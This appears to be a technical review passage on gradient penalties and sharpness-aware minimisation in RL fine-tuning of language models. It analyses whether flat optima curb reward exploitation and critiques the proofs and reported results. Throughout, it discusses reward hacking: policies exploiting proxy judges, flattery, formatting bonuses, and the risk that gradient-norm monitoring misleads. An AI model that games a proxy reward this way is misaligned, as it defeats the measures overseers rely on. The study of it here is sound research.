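Researchers developed both techniques for supervised learning, where many studies connect flat optima with good performance on new data. Foret and colleagues proposed SAM in 2021. In the same year, Barrett and Dherin described implicit gradient regularisation, the tendency of ordinary gradient descent to behave as if its loss already contained a small gradient penalty. Zhao and colleagues added the penalty explicitly in 2022. In 2023, Karakida and colleagues introduced an efficient way to compute it and showed that SAM corresponds to a gradient penalty with particular settings. Ackermann and colleagues adopted this version and,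 to their knowledge, were the first to use it in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models.

### Computing the penalty with a second gradient

Optimisers usually minimise a loss, so let $L(\theta) = -J(\theta)$ and let $g = \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$ be its gradient. With a penalty of strength $\gamma$, the loss becomes

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert g \rVert^2$$

The squared norm is the sum of the squared derivatives. By the chain rule, the gradient of half the squared norm is $Hg$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss. The gradient of the penalised loss is therefore $g + \gamma Hg$.

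As in CAPO, the Hessian is far too large to store, but the method needs only the product $Hg$, which describes how the gradient changes when the parameters move along $g$. A finite difference estimates it by making a small move of that kind and computing the gradient again:

$$Hg \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta + \varepsilon g) - \nabla L(\theta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small number unrelated to PPO's clipping band. The loss is higher at the new point, so the policy earns less reward there. The estimate requires one more forward and backward pass but no second derivatives.

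Ackermann and colleagues write the penalty at three different strengths, which matters to anyone copying a value of $\gamma$. The objective in their theory would add $2\gamma Hg$ to the gradient, their update rule adds $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}Hg$, and their pseudocode adds $\gamma Hg$. The formulas below follow the pseudocode.

The penalty uses the gradient of the average reward. In *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead use the gradient of a single response's negative log-probability, which requires no scorer, and give higher rewards to responses for which this gradient has a smaller norm. Longer responses have smaller gradient norms, and when Wen and colleagues left out their correction for length, responses grew much longer and accuracy collapsed, so a gradient norm used as the reward can be exploited like any other proxy.

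### One update, step by step

An update with the gradient penalty goes as follows:

1. The policy generates rollouts, the scoring procedure rates them and the trainer computes advantages, all as in ordinary training.
2. A backward pass gives the first gradient, $g_1$, which the trainer clips to a length of 10.
3. The trainer moves the parameters to $\theta + \varepsilon g_1$, with $\varepsilon = 0.001$. Only the transformer blocks move, which contain the attention, feed-forward and normalisation layers. The embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output layer stay as they were.
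4. A backward pass at this point, on the same rollouts with the same rewards, gives the second gradient, $g_2$, which the trainer also clips to 10.
5. The trainer combines the two into $g_1 + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}(g_2 - g_1)$.
6. It restores the original weights from a saved copy.
7. It clips the combined gradient to a length of 1 and passes it to Adam, which takes the step.

Ackermann and colleagues clipped gradients at 10 to keep spikes from destabilising training. The clipping also limits the parameter movement in step 3 to 0.01, which is 0.001 times the longest gradient allowed. Where the loss is steepest, both raw gradients can be longer than 10, and clipping then makes them equally long. Their difference measures only how far the gradient turned, so the penalty loses the information about how much steeper the loss became.

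Karakida and colleagues found that an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.05 worked best in supervised learning. Ackermann and colleagues chose 0.001 after initial trials and used it throughout. They had to tune both $\gamma$ and the KL penalty when training with reward models, but in the mathematics experiments they set $\gamma$ to 0.001 without tuning.

### How the penalty relates to SAM

SAM minimises the worst loss within a radius $\rho$ of the current parameters:

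$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon)$$

Finding the worst point exactly would take a lot of computation, so SAM approximates it by moving a distance $\rho$ from $\theta$ in the direction of the gradient, to $\theta + \rho\, g_1 / \lVert g_1 \rVert$. It computes the gradient there, then returns to $\theta$ and uses that gradient for the update.

The combined gradient from step 5 can also be written as

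$$\left(1 - \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\right) g_1 + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\, g_2$$

With $\varepsilon$ fixed at 0.001, the value of $\gamma$ determines how the two gradients mix:

| $\gamma$ | Combined gradient |
|---|---|
| 0.0003 | $0.7\,g_1 + 0.3\,g_2$ |
| 0.001 | $g_2$ |
| 0.01 | $10\,g_2 - 9\,g_1$ |
| 0.03 | $30\,g_2 - 29\,g_1$ |

When $\gamma$ equals $\varepsilon$, the first gradient drops out and the update is SAM without normalisation. The only difference from SAM is that the distance the parameters move grows with the gradient instead of being fixed at $\rho$. Ackermann and colleagues used this setting in all their mathematics experiments, so those experiments in effect tested a form of SAM.

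At $\gamma = 0.03$, the value used in several experiments with a reward model, the update extrapolates far beyond both gradients. If a parameter's derivative is 1.00 at the original point and 1.01 at the perturbed point, the combined derivative is 1.30, and it rises to 4 if the derivative at the perturbed point is 1.10. Any error in the small difference between the gradients is also multiplied by thirty.

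### What the penalty changes near an optimum

The effect is easiest to see on the earlier one-dimensional example, now written as the loss $L(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}hx^2$ with curvature $h$. The first gradient is $hx$. At the perturbed point, $x + \varepsilon hx$, the gradient is $hx(1 + \varepsilon h)$. The combined gradient is then

$$hx\,(1 + \gamma h)$$

A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ now multiplies $x$ by $1 - \eta h(1 + \gamma h)$, so the stability limit of 2 applies to $\eta h(1 + \gamma h)$ instead of $\eta h$. With $\eta = 0.15$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the product for a sharp optimum with $h = 10$ is 1.5 without the penalty and 3.0 with it. Plain gradient descent overshoots but halves its distance from the optimum at each step, while the penalised version doubles it. For a flat optimum with $h = 1$, the product rises only from 0.15 to 0.165, and training converges slightly faster.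 The greatest curvature at which training can converge falls from 13.3 to about 7.6.

The optimum stays at zero, because both gradients are zero there, and its depth doesn't change. If a narrow exploit has a higher proxy reward than a broad honest solution, it is still the better optimum under the penalised objective. The penalty can only make it harder for training to settle at the exploit.

With Adam and no noise, the penalty would have practically no effect on the example loss, because it multiplies the gradient by a constant, $1 + \gamma h$, and Adam cancels constant factors. In a real network trained with Adam, the penalty must work by changing the gradient's direction, how a parameter's gradients compare with earlier ones, or the balance between signal and noise. The stability threshold is best taken as an intuition for plain gradient descent.

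The penalty also changes how quickly a policy approaches an optimum. Consider a policy with only two possible responses, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0, and a single parameter $\theta$ that gives the rewarded response the probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$. The average reward is $p$ and its gradient is $p(1-p)$, which grows until $p$ reaches one half and then shrinks. With $\gamma = 5$, the exact penalty multiplies the gradient by 0.64 when $p$ is 0.1 and by 1.36 when $p$ is 0.9. It therefore slows the learning of a behaviour while $p$ is below one half and speeds it up afterwards. The early slowdown would delay an exploit, but also a newly discovered correct method.

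### Reusing rollouts and choosing which layers to perturb

The second gradient should come from rollouts that the perturbed policy has generated, but the algorithm reuses the ones it already has. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces some bias. The two-response policy shows how large the bias can be. Let $p$ be 0.8, so that the gradient is 0.16, and let the perturbation lower $p$ to 0.7. New rollouts would give a gradient of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. In the old rollouts, 80% have an advantage of 0.2 and 20% have an advantage of −0.8. At the perturbed point, the derivatives of the two log-probabilities are 0.3 and −0.7, so the old rollouts give

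$$0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times (-0.8) \times (-0.7) = 0.16$$

This equals the first gradient, so the difference is zero and the penalty disappears.

The general reason is that the curvature of the average reward has two parts. If $s$ is the gradient of a response's log-probability and $A$ its advantage, the Hessian of $J$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\, s s^\top\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[A\, \nabla^2_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

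The first part arises because the policy would generate different responses if its parameters changed. The responses in a reused batch are fixed, so only the second part remains. This part is zero for the two-response policy but usually not for a transformer, so the algorithm still has an effect, though it computes only part of the penalty in the formula.

Importance weights would restore the missing part by multiplying each rollout's contribution by the ratio of its new to its old probability. Ackermann and colleagues compared this and other variants by training Pythia 1B, a small open model, to summarise forum posts. A stronger reward model, which the policy did not train on, judged the summaries against reference summaries. The win rates come from one random seed per setting:

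| Variant | $\gamma$ = 0.0003 | $\gamma$ = 0.001 | $\gamma$ = 0.003 | $\gamma$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused rollouts, transformer blocks only | 48.7% | 58.4% | 55.5% | 47.6% |
| Reused rollouts with importance weights | 52.2% | 49.4% | 54.6% | 42.9% |
| New rollouts | 53.0% | 49.3% | 48.5% | 39.3% |
| Reused rollouts, all layers | 48.9% | 49.1% | 53.6% | 47.0% |

The standard version does best at $\gamma = 0.001$, where it coincides with unnormalised SAM. Its score is about ten points lower when the penalty is three times weaker or ten times stronger. In another of their experiments, training the same model on the same task with an ordinary KL penalty gave 62.2%, though the number of steps may have differed.

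The win rate with new rollouts falls steadily as $\gamma$ rises, although in theory they should be the best choice. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to a noisier gradient estimate, and the formula supports their explanation. If two separate batches have independent noise of equal size, the noise in the combined gradient is 0.76 times that of a single gradient at the weakest setting and 13.5 times at the strongest. Reused rollouts put much the same noise into both gradients, and most of it cancels in the difference. The importance weights ranged from about 0.6 to 1.4, which Ackermann and colleagues take to mean that the two policies are close enough to leave the weights out.

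Perturbing all layers was clearly worse only at $\gamma = 0.001$, where the gap was nine points. At the other three settings, the gap was two points or less. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that perturbing the embedding layer has a disproportionately large effect on the model. The table shows that the method is sensitive to $\gamma$, but with one seed per entry and win rates that rise and fall along a row, it isn't enough to determine which variant is best.

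### Occasional SAM steps to preserve diversity

*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) uses SAM for a different purpose, to preserve variety in a model's correct solutions. Reinforcement learning with a correctness check tends to make a model repeat the solutions it already favours, while rarer correct ones disappear. Researchers usually measure this with Pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ sampled answers is correct. Training typically raises Pass@1, but with hundreds of samples the original model often matches or beats the trained one.

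To analyse a single SAM step, Kim and colleagues write $s_i$ for the gradient of the log-probability of rollout $i$ and $\hat g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i s_i$ for the ordinary policy gradient, which points towards higher reward. With learning rate $\alpha$, the step is approximately

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\left(\hat g - \rho\,\frac{M \hat g}{\lVert \hat g \rVert}\right), \qquad M = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, s_i s_i^\top$$

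They call $\hat g$ the score part and the correction the flatness part. Collecting the terms for each rollout makes the effect clearer:

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,(1 - \rho\, c_i)\, s_i, \qquad c_i = \frac{s_i^\top \hat g}{\lVert \hat g \rVert}$$

The number $c_i$ measures how far a rollout's gradient points in the direction of the whole update. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.01 and two correct rollouts have $c_i$ of 20 and 5. SAM multiplies their advantages by 0.8 and 0.95, so the solution that dominates the update loses more weight. A wrong rollout with $c_i = -10$ gets a factor of 1.1, so the update lowers its probability more.

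$M$ estimates the part of the curvature that reused rollouts miss without importance weights. The loss that Kim and colleagues analyse supplies those weights through its ratio of new to old probabilities. They neglect the rest of the curvature, which they expect to cancel because advantages average to zero within a group. The cancellation holds if the network behaves almost linearly in its parameters. If it were exact, the penalty that Ackermann and colleagues compute would vanish, as it does for the two-response policy.

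Their analysis also includes a proposition that SAM widens the gap between common and rare correct solutions no more than GRPO does. The proposition assumes that the flatness correction, summed over training, is at least as large as the neglected terms. By their own equations, this assumption is equivalent to the conclusion, so the claim needs support from measurements. During training, the log-probability gap between common and rare correct solutions was smaller with SAM, and the rare ones kept more of their probability.

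Applied naively, SAM did serious damage. In an ablation with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using it at every tenth update raised average Pass@256 from 63.1% to 64.6%, but lowered Pass@1 from 15.2% to 9.8%. Kim and colleagues added three modifications:

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 15.2% | 63.1% |
| With periodic SAM | 9.8% | 64.6% |
| SAM, radius shrinking over training | 13.8% | 65.5% |
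| SAM, mean subtracted from gradients | 11.6% | 64.7% |
| SAM, radius scaled by success rate | 15.5% | 65.8% |
| SAM with all three | 15.0% | 67.5% |

Scaling the radius by the share of correct answers in the batch helps most. This makes the perturbation small when the policy rarely succeeds, so SAM works here largely because the method limits the perturbation. In a separate run with a 0.5B model, the training reward collapsed to zero when the radius did not shrink over time, so seeking flat optima does not guarantee stable training.

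For the main experiments, they trained two small models on the MATH dataset with six rollouts per problem and three seeds, and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks. They also tested a larger model and a programming model. Besides GRPO and CISPO, they used DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit that discards groups in which all rollouts earn the same reward. Each pair gives Pass@1 and Pass@256:

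| Model and algorithm | Without SAM | With SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO | 15.6 / 64.8 | 15.2 / 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO | 16.3 / 65.2 | 16.3 / 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, CISPO | 15.7 / 65.5 | 15.6 / 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GRPO | 6.5 / 48.4 | 6.5 / 50.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, DAPO | 6.7 / 47.9 | 6.4 / 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, CISPO | 6.7 / 47.4 | 6.6 / 48.7 |
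| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GRPO | 18.5 / 59.4 | 18.2 / 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, GRPO, programming | 56.7 / 85.6 | 54.5 / 89.6 |

Pass@256 rises with SAM in all eight comparisons, which is encouraging, but most of the individual gains are uncertain. Kim and colleagues report two sets of 95% intervals for the same GRPO runs, one about two and a half times as wide as the other. The narrow ones look like mislabelled standard deviations, because a 95% interval from three seeds extends about two and a half standard deviations either side of the mean. The wide intervals with and without SAM overlap in every mathematics comparison. More than half of the gain for the first model in the table comes from one competition, AIME 2026, which has only 30 problems. The programming result is clearer because the intervals don't overlap, although SAM also lowers Pass@1 by two points and the untrained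 model still has the highest Pass@256, at 91.5%.

Kim and colleagues also counted the problems each model could solve at least once in 256 attempts. After GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems it had solved before training, averaged over the benchmarks. With SAM, the figure was 2.8%. SAM also raised the share of newly solved problems from 5.4% to 6.3%. The SAM-trained model was in a flatter region, where small random changes to its parameters raised the loss on a fixed batch of 32 prompts by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.44 after GRPO.

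SAM added negligible overhead because generating rollouts takes up most of each update. On the 3B model, a SAM step took 90.56 seconds and an ordinary step took 90.17. Using SAM every fifth update instead of every tenth improved coverage at large $K$ but noticeably lowered Pass@1, so the interval mainly sets the strength of the regularisation.

To save memory, Kim and colleagues don't keep a copy of the original weights. They use the gradient at the perturbed point to recompute the displacement, then subtract it. The weights therefore return to $\theta - \frac{\rho}{\lVert g_1 \rVert}(g_2 - g_1)$ rather than exactly to $\theta$. The difference has the form of a small gradient-penalty step, and the learning rate doesn't scale it down. Based on a series expansion, they consider it negligible for a radius of up to 0.01.

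None of these experiments measures reward exploitation. Preserving rare accepted responses would also preserve a rare exploit, as CISPO's protection of rare tokens would. If the exploit already dominates, the same effect might preserve some legitimate solutions.

### SAM in the output layer for preference training

Kim and colleagues describe their work as the first to apply SAM to a later stage of language model training, but Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) had already done so in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Its loss depends only on how much more probable the preferred response becomes relative to the rejected one, so the loss can fall even when both lose probability, as long as the rejected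 one loses more. The lost probability tends to go to whatever output was already most likely under the model, which is known as the squeezing effect.

Luo and colleagues analyse it in a simplified model where only the last layer learns. They track the error between the predicted probabilities and the target, and find that one update multiplies the error along a direction with curvature $\lambda$ by approximately

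$$1 - \eta\mu\,\lambda\,(1 + \tilde\rho\lambda)$$

where $\mu$ is the squared length of the layer's input and $\tilde\rho$ is a rescaled SAM radius. The factor $1 + \tilde\rho\lambda$ plays the same part as $1 + \gamma h$ in the quadratic example. For rejected responses the learning rate is in effect negative, so the error grows, and it grows fastest where curvature is high. SAM slows this growth if its radius is negative as well. In practice trainers put a minus sign on the rejected response's term in the loss, and an ordinary positive radius then has the desired effect.

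Their method perturbs only the output layer, one of the two parts that Ackermann and colleagues leave alone. This layer holds 4.6% of the trainable parameters in Pythia-2.8B and 1.8% in Mistral-7B. The method can compute its perturbation without a second full pass through the network, and it adds 2–3% to training time. Full SAM would nearly double the time per step, because this kind of training spends no time generating rollouts.

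With Pythia-2.8B, the win rate against human-preferred responses, as judged by GPT-5-mini, rose from 56.4% to 60.5% on a dialogue dataset and from 34.8% to 36.6% on summaries. All four win rates in the test improved with a radius of 0.0001, but all four were below those of plain DPO with a radius of 0.01. On Mistral-7B, the trace of the Hessian, a measure of total curvature, was about 11% lower than with ordinary training, so the solution was only moderately flatter.

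Luo and colleagues tested one harmful consequence of the squeezing effect by training Gemma-2B-IT on responses to harmful requests. DPO lowered the model's refusal rate on test prompts from 72.3% to 70.8%, while DPO with SAM in the output layer raised it to 75.4%. Filtering out the training pairs most likely to cause squeezing raised the rate to 78.5% alone and to 87.7% when combined with SAM. The study did not compare a rising proxy reward with true quality.

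## Why a flat optimum might mean a more accurate reward

Seeking flat optima would help limit reward exploitation if proxy rewards tend to be more accurate there, and Ackermann and colleagues give a theoretical argument that this is the case. Ideally, they would train the policy to maximise the proxy reward minus a multiple of the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's current responses, so that the policy avoids regions where the proxy ranks responses badly. Computing that loss would require new human comparisons throughout training, so they replace it with the squared gradient norm, which can be computed without them.

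The substitution relies on three claims. First, a gradient penalty favours optima that are flat in parameter space. Second, at a flat optimum, the policy rarely generates two similar responses with very different proxy rewards. Third, if the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, the proxy must be wrong for at least one response in such a pair.

### From a small gradient to a flat optimum

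Ackermann and colleagues call a maximum $\theta^*$ flat if no parameter change $\epsilon$ up to a length $E$ lowers the average proxy reward by more than a tolerance $\tau$:

$$J(\theta^*) - J(\theta^* + \epsilon) \le \tau \quad \text{whenever } \lVert \epsilon \rVert \le E$$

By the mean value theorem, the difference in reward between two parameter points is at most their distance times the gradient norm somewhere between them. A region where the gradient norm is small throughout is therefore flat. Consistent with this, Barrett and Dherin's experiments with deep networks in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020) found that the small penalty implicit in ordinary gradient descent biases training towards flat minima.

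The inequality requires a small gradient across the whole region, but the penalty measures the gradient only at the current parameters. Because the gradient is zero at the top of even a narrow peak, the penalty can detect such a peak only while noise or finite steps keep the policy away from the top.

The form of the penalty also matters. *When Will Gradient Regularization Be Harmful?* (2024) penalises the gradient norm itself and treats this as equivalent to penalising its square, but the two penalties differ in strength, though they push in the same direction. On the earlier loss $\tfrac{1}{2}hx^2$, with $h = 10$ and $x = 0.001$, the ordinary gradient is 0.01. A penalty of $0.1\lVert g \rVert$ adds 1 to it, while $\tfrac{0.1}{2}\lVert g \rVert^2$ adds only 0.01. The squared penalty, which Ackermann and colleagues use, weakens as the policy approaches the optimum, so it puts less pressure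 on a policy that has almost settled on a sharp optimum.

### From a flat optimum to few sharp pairs

The second claim concerns responses rather than parameters. The theory treats a response as a point in a continuous space, like the forces a robot applies to its joints. The policy's response to a prompt $x$ is a mean response $\mu_\theta(x)$ plus Gaussian noise $Z$ with a fixed spread.

Two responses form a sharp pair if they lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other but their proxy rewards differ by more than $K$. A policy is $(\delta, K, \rho)$-pairwise robust if two independent responses to the same prompt form a sharp pair with probability at most $\rho$:

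$$P\big(\lVert y_1 - y_2 \rVert \le \delta,\ |R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)| > K\big) \le \rho$$

Proposition 3.3 in the paper derives a value of $\rho$ from flatness. It assumes that the proxy is smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most $B$ per unit of distance between responses. Let $D$ be a distance by which the mean response can move in any direction without costing more than $\tau$ in average reward. The slope of the proxy at the mean response is then at most

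$$Q = \frac{\tau}{D} + \frac{B}{2}D + B\,\mathbb{E}\lVert Z \rVert$$

Flatness limits the slope at the mean, and smoothness limits how much steeper the proxy can get further away. If $K/\delta$ exceeds $Q$, there are no sharp pairs within a radius $r$ of the mean, so at least one response of a sharp pair must lie outside it:

$$r = \frac{1}{B}\left(\frac{K}{\delta} - Q\right), \qquad \rho = 2\,P(\lVert Z \rVert > r)$$

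Suppose, in a one-dimensional example, that $B = 1$, $D = 1$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and a pair is sharp if its rewards differ by more than 2 within a distance of 1. With a tolerance of $\tau = 0.1$, the slope is at most 1.0 and the radius is 1.0, so at most 9% of pairs are sharp. With $\tau = 0.6$, the radius shrinks to 0.5 and the limit on the share of sharp pairs rises to 63%.

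### From sharp pairs to an inaccurate reward

For the last claim, Ackermann and colleagues assume that the true reward is Lipschitz continuous, which means that it cannot change faster than a fixed rate $L$:

$$|R^*(x,y_1) - R^*(x,y_2)| \le L\,\lVert y_1 - y_2 \rVert$$

Two responses within a distance $\delta$ can then differ by at most $L\delta$ in true reward. If the proxy separates them by more than $K$, and $K$ is larger than $L\delta$, the proxy exaggerates the difference or reverses it. Proposition 3.4 turns this into a lower bound on the excess Bradley-Terry loss, the amount by which the proxy's loss exceeds that of the true reward:

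$$\mathcal{L}_{BT}(R) - \mathcal{L}_{BT}(R^*) \ge 2\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P(\text{sharp pair})$$

With $K = 2$ and $L\delta = 0.5$, the proxy gives one response at least an 88% chance of winning the comparison, but its true chance is at most 62%. The difference is at least 0.258, and twice the square of 0.258 is 0.133. If 10% of the policy's pairs are sharp, the excess loss is at least 0.013.

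This is small, since a reward model that gives every comparison even odds has a loss of 0.69. The bound is also loose. In the mildest case the assumptions allow, with a true chance of 62% and a predicted one of 88%, the excess loss from these pairs is 0.022. If the true chance is 38%, so that the proxy scores the wrong response higher, the excess loss is 0.071. The bound can't reflect how extreme an error is, because it never exceeds 0.5 times the share of sharp pairs.

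Proposition 3.3 gives an upper bound on the share of sharp pairs, and Proposition 3.4 gives a lower bound on the loss that those pairs cause. Flattening the optimum therefore reduces that lower bound, but the loss can remain high for other reasons, so the two propositions do not guarantee that a flatter optimum means a more accurate reward.

The argument shows that many sharp pairs would make the proxy inaccurate and would also be incompatible with a sufficiently flat optimum. This is a reason to expect sharpness and reward error to be correlated, but neither strictly implies the other. For example, an optimum can be sharp in parameter space because small parameter changes drastically alter the policy's responses, even if the proxy is gentle and correct.

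### Tokens instead of continuous actions

A language model samples discrete tokens rather than adding Gaussian noise to a mean response, and there is no obvious distance between two texts. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest measuring distance between the model's internal representations of the responses.

Their proof builds on earlier work in robotics-style control. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a policy at a flat maximum keeps its reward when something disturbs its actions. In one test, agents had to reach a goal in an area with a narrow gap between two obstacles. Agents trained with PPO took the shortest path, close to the obstacles, while those trained with PPO and SAM avoided the gap and kept a safer distance.

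They also trained simulated robots to move, with five random seeds per task, and then added noise to the actions. On the HalfCheetah task, the noise reduced the PPO agent's reward from 4,758 to 1,469 and the SAM-trained agent's reward from 6,523 to 4,949. SAM also reduced the drop in reward on the other two tasks. These results support the link between flat parameters and robust actions in tasks with continuous actions.

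Lee and Yoon also tested two tasks with discrete actions, adding the noise to the scores from which the policy computes its action probabilities. On CartPole, where an agent balances a pole, the noise reduced PPO's result by 36 of 500 points and that of PPO with SAM by 19. On LunarLander, a landing simulation, PPO lost 25 of 200 points and PPO with SAM lost 12. This noise changes how often the policy chooses each action, but it doesn't make one action similar to another, so the results don't provide the distance that Proposition 3.3 needs for text.

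They also added random noise to the training rewards, and SAM again reduced the harm. But random noise averages out over many rollouts, whereas the error in an exploitable proxy is the same every time.

Image generation fits the theory more closely because small changes to an image have a natural size. *Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) replaces an image's score with an estimate of the lowest score among slightly altered versions of that image, so a high-scoring image with low-scoring neighbours no longer gets a high reward. Combining this with flattening in parameter space reduced exploitation most. This is good evidence that some exploits are sharp in the space of outputs, but a text has no equally simple set of neighbours.

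### How far the guarantee reaches

The proof of Proposition 3.3 has a gap in its treatment of $D$. A parameter change $\epsilon$ moves the mean response by approximately $J_\mu\epsilon$, where $J_\mu$ is the Jacobian of the mean response with respect to the parameters. Lee and Yoon show that this movement is at most $\lVert J_\mu \rVert E$, and then treat every movement up to that length as harmless. Ackermann and colleagues reuse this step.

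The norm of the Jacobian measures its effect in the direction where responses move most easily, but the guarantee must hold in every direction. Suppose the Jacobian multiplies movements by 10 in one direction and by 0.1 in another, and $E$ is 0.1. The norm gives a radius of 1. But in the weak direction, no allowed parameter change moves the mean response by more than 0.01, so flatness gives no information about the reward beyond that distance. A valid radius seems to need the smallest singular value of the Jacobian, which measures its effect in the weakest direction.

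Ackermann and colleagues assume that the Jacobian has full row rank, which makes this smallest value positive. The proof therefore looks repairable, but the corrected guarantee can be very weak. With $D = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the first term of $Q$ alone is 10. In the example above, $K/\delta$ was only 2, so the proposition would no longer limit the share of sharp pairs.

Lee and Yoon discuss the concern that the Jacobian of a deep network may be too large, and mention weight decay and gradient clipping as remedies. A small Jacobian is the greater problem for the guarantee, because a policy whose responses hardly depend on its parameters looks flat under almost any reward.

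The smoothness assumption is restrictive too. If $B$ were 6 instead of 1 in the example, the noise term in $Q$ would by itself be 2.4, which exceeds $K/\delta$. The proposition would then guarantee nothing, even at a perfectly flat optimum. A judge that abruptly raises its score for odd formatting would have a very large $B$. The guarantee is most useful for proxies without sudden jumps, although such jumps are an obvious source of exploits.

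### Can a mathematics reward be smooth?

In arithmetic, a single digit can separate a right answer from a wrong one. If similarity means similar text, the true reward can therefore change by 1 between two almost identical responses, so $L\delta$ must be at least 1. Under Proposition 3.4, a pair is then sharp only if its proxy rewards differ by more than 1. A checker that returns only 0 or 1 never produces such a pair, so the bound is zero no matter how many wrong answers the checker accepts.

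Ackermann and colleagues answer that distance should reflect meaning. Two solutions that end in 12 and 13 would then be far apart, while two versions of the same solution with different brackets would be close. The true reward could be smooth under this distance, and a judge that gives extra reward for the brackets would make the reward change sharply between nearby solutions. They concede that the true reward in reasoning tasks could also be seen as nonzero only for one answer in one specific format, which would break the smoothness assumption.

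Semantic distance makes the third claim more plausible but the second harder to justify. If formatting hardly affects distance, a bonus for brackets makes the proxy reward jump between responses that are almost no distance apart, which violates the smoothness that Proposition 3.3 requires. The same distance measure has to make the true reward gradual, the proxy smooth and the policy's responses approximately Gaussian, and no one has shown that distance between a language model's internal representations does all of this. If a small model can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, it may well represent them almost identically, and the true reward would then jump over almost no distance too.

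Even with an ideal distance measure, the argument covers only some exploits. For example, a fluent derivation with a false conclusion may be far in meaning from any correct solution. If a judge accepts it, the judge's mistake may not show up as a sharp pair.

### Flat but wrong

Some proxies are inaccurate without being sharp anywhere. The simplest gives every response the same reward, so it has no sharp pairs and every policy is a perfectly flat optimum. Yet for two responses whose true rewards differ by 2, its excess loss is 0.33, about 25 times the floor in the worked example. A more realistic example is a reward model that prefers flattering answers. Rewording the flattery hardly changes the score, so a policy can settle on a broad plateau of flattering responses.

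The Bradley-Terry loss can miss complete exploitation because it compares the policy's responses only with one another. Suppose a policy gives either an honest response or an exploit. The proxy scores the exploit 2 higher, while the true reward scores the honest response 2 higher. The excess loss is 0.76 when half the responses are exploits, 0.03 when 99% are, and zero when all are, because the responses are then all alike. The gradient norm also falls to zero, since all rollouts have the same reward. A policy that has fully adopted an exploit can therefore have both a low gradient norm and a small excess loss.

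Ackermann and colleagues say they haven't shown that the penalty prevents convergence to flat but incorrect regions. They add that it could even cause exploitation there, and that monitoring the gradient norm would then be misleading. They did not observe this in their experiments and knew of no proxy rewards with such maxima. Other researchers, however, have since planted loopholes and tested the penalty against them.

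A commenter in the online discussion *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies* doubts the premise more generally. The commenter argues that exploits are not a natural category for the model or the reward function, so it would be surprising if a simple property such as sensitivity to parameter changes identified them. Another participant replies that it would be interesting to compare the reward around exploiting solutions with the reward elsewhere. The small experiment from *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* did roughly that, but its result was hard to interpret because the reward scales differed.

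Work on reinforcement learning with a learned model of the environment comes closer to the missing guarantee. *Improving Model-Based Reinforcement Learning by Converging to Flatter Minima* derives bounds under which lower sharpness in the learned model narrows the gap between the policy that is best in that model and the one that is truly best. The nearest equivalent in fine-tuning would be to train a flatter reward model, whereas Ackermann and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and flatten the policy's optimum.

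### What measures of flatness can miss

The first link in the argument is also subject to an older dispute about whether flatness in parameter space is meaningful. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that one can change a network's sharpness without changing what the network computes. In many networks, multiplying the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 leaves every output the same.

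The curvature at a minimum can change even when the network's output does not. Suppose a network has two positive weights, $a$ and $b$, and outputs $ab$. If the correct output is 1 and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$, the greatest curvature at a minimum is $a^2 + b^2$. Changing the weights from 1 and 1 to 10 and 0.1 raises this curvature from 2 to 100.01 but leaves the output at 1. The gradient norm just off the minimum also increases. A gradient penalty can therefore be lower for one of two policies that produce exactly the same responses, and training can reduce the penalty by rebalancing layers without making the proxy more accurate.

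Adaptive sharpness addresses this objection by scaling each weight's perturbation to the size of the weight. In the two-weight network, a 1% change in each weight then has the same effect in both versions, so the adaptive curvature is 2 in both. Transformers allow similar rescaling, for example between the two attention matrices whose product determines how strongly tokens attend to each other. Ackermann and colleagues penalise the ordinary gradient norm, so the objection still applies to their method. It is weaker for two short runs that start from the same pretrained weights than for arbitrary networks, because training is unlikely to rescale layers tenfold by accident.

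Another way around the problem is to measure flatness in terms of the policy's behaviour. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) seeks a policy for which all policies within a certain KL divergence also have high reward. Rescaling layers doesn't affect this divergence, and the divergence can be used with discrete tokens without defining a distance between texts. However, the method aims to preserve abilities during later fine-tuning, and a policy with a robustly high proxy reward could still be exploiting the proxy.

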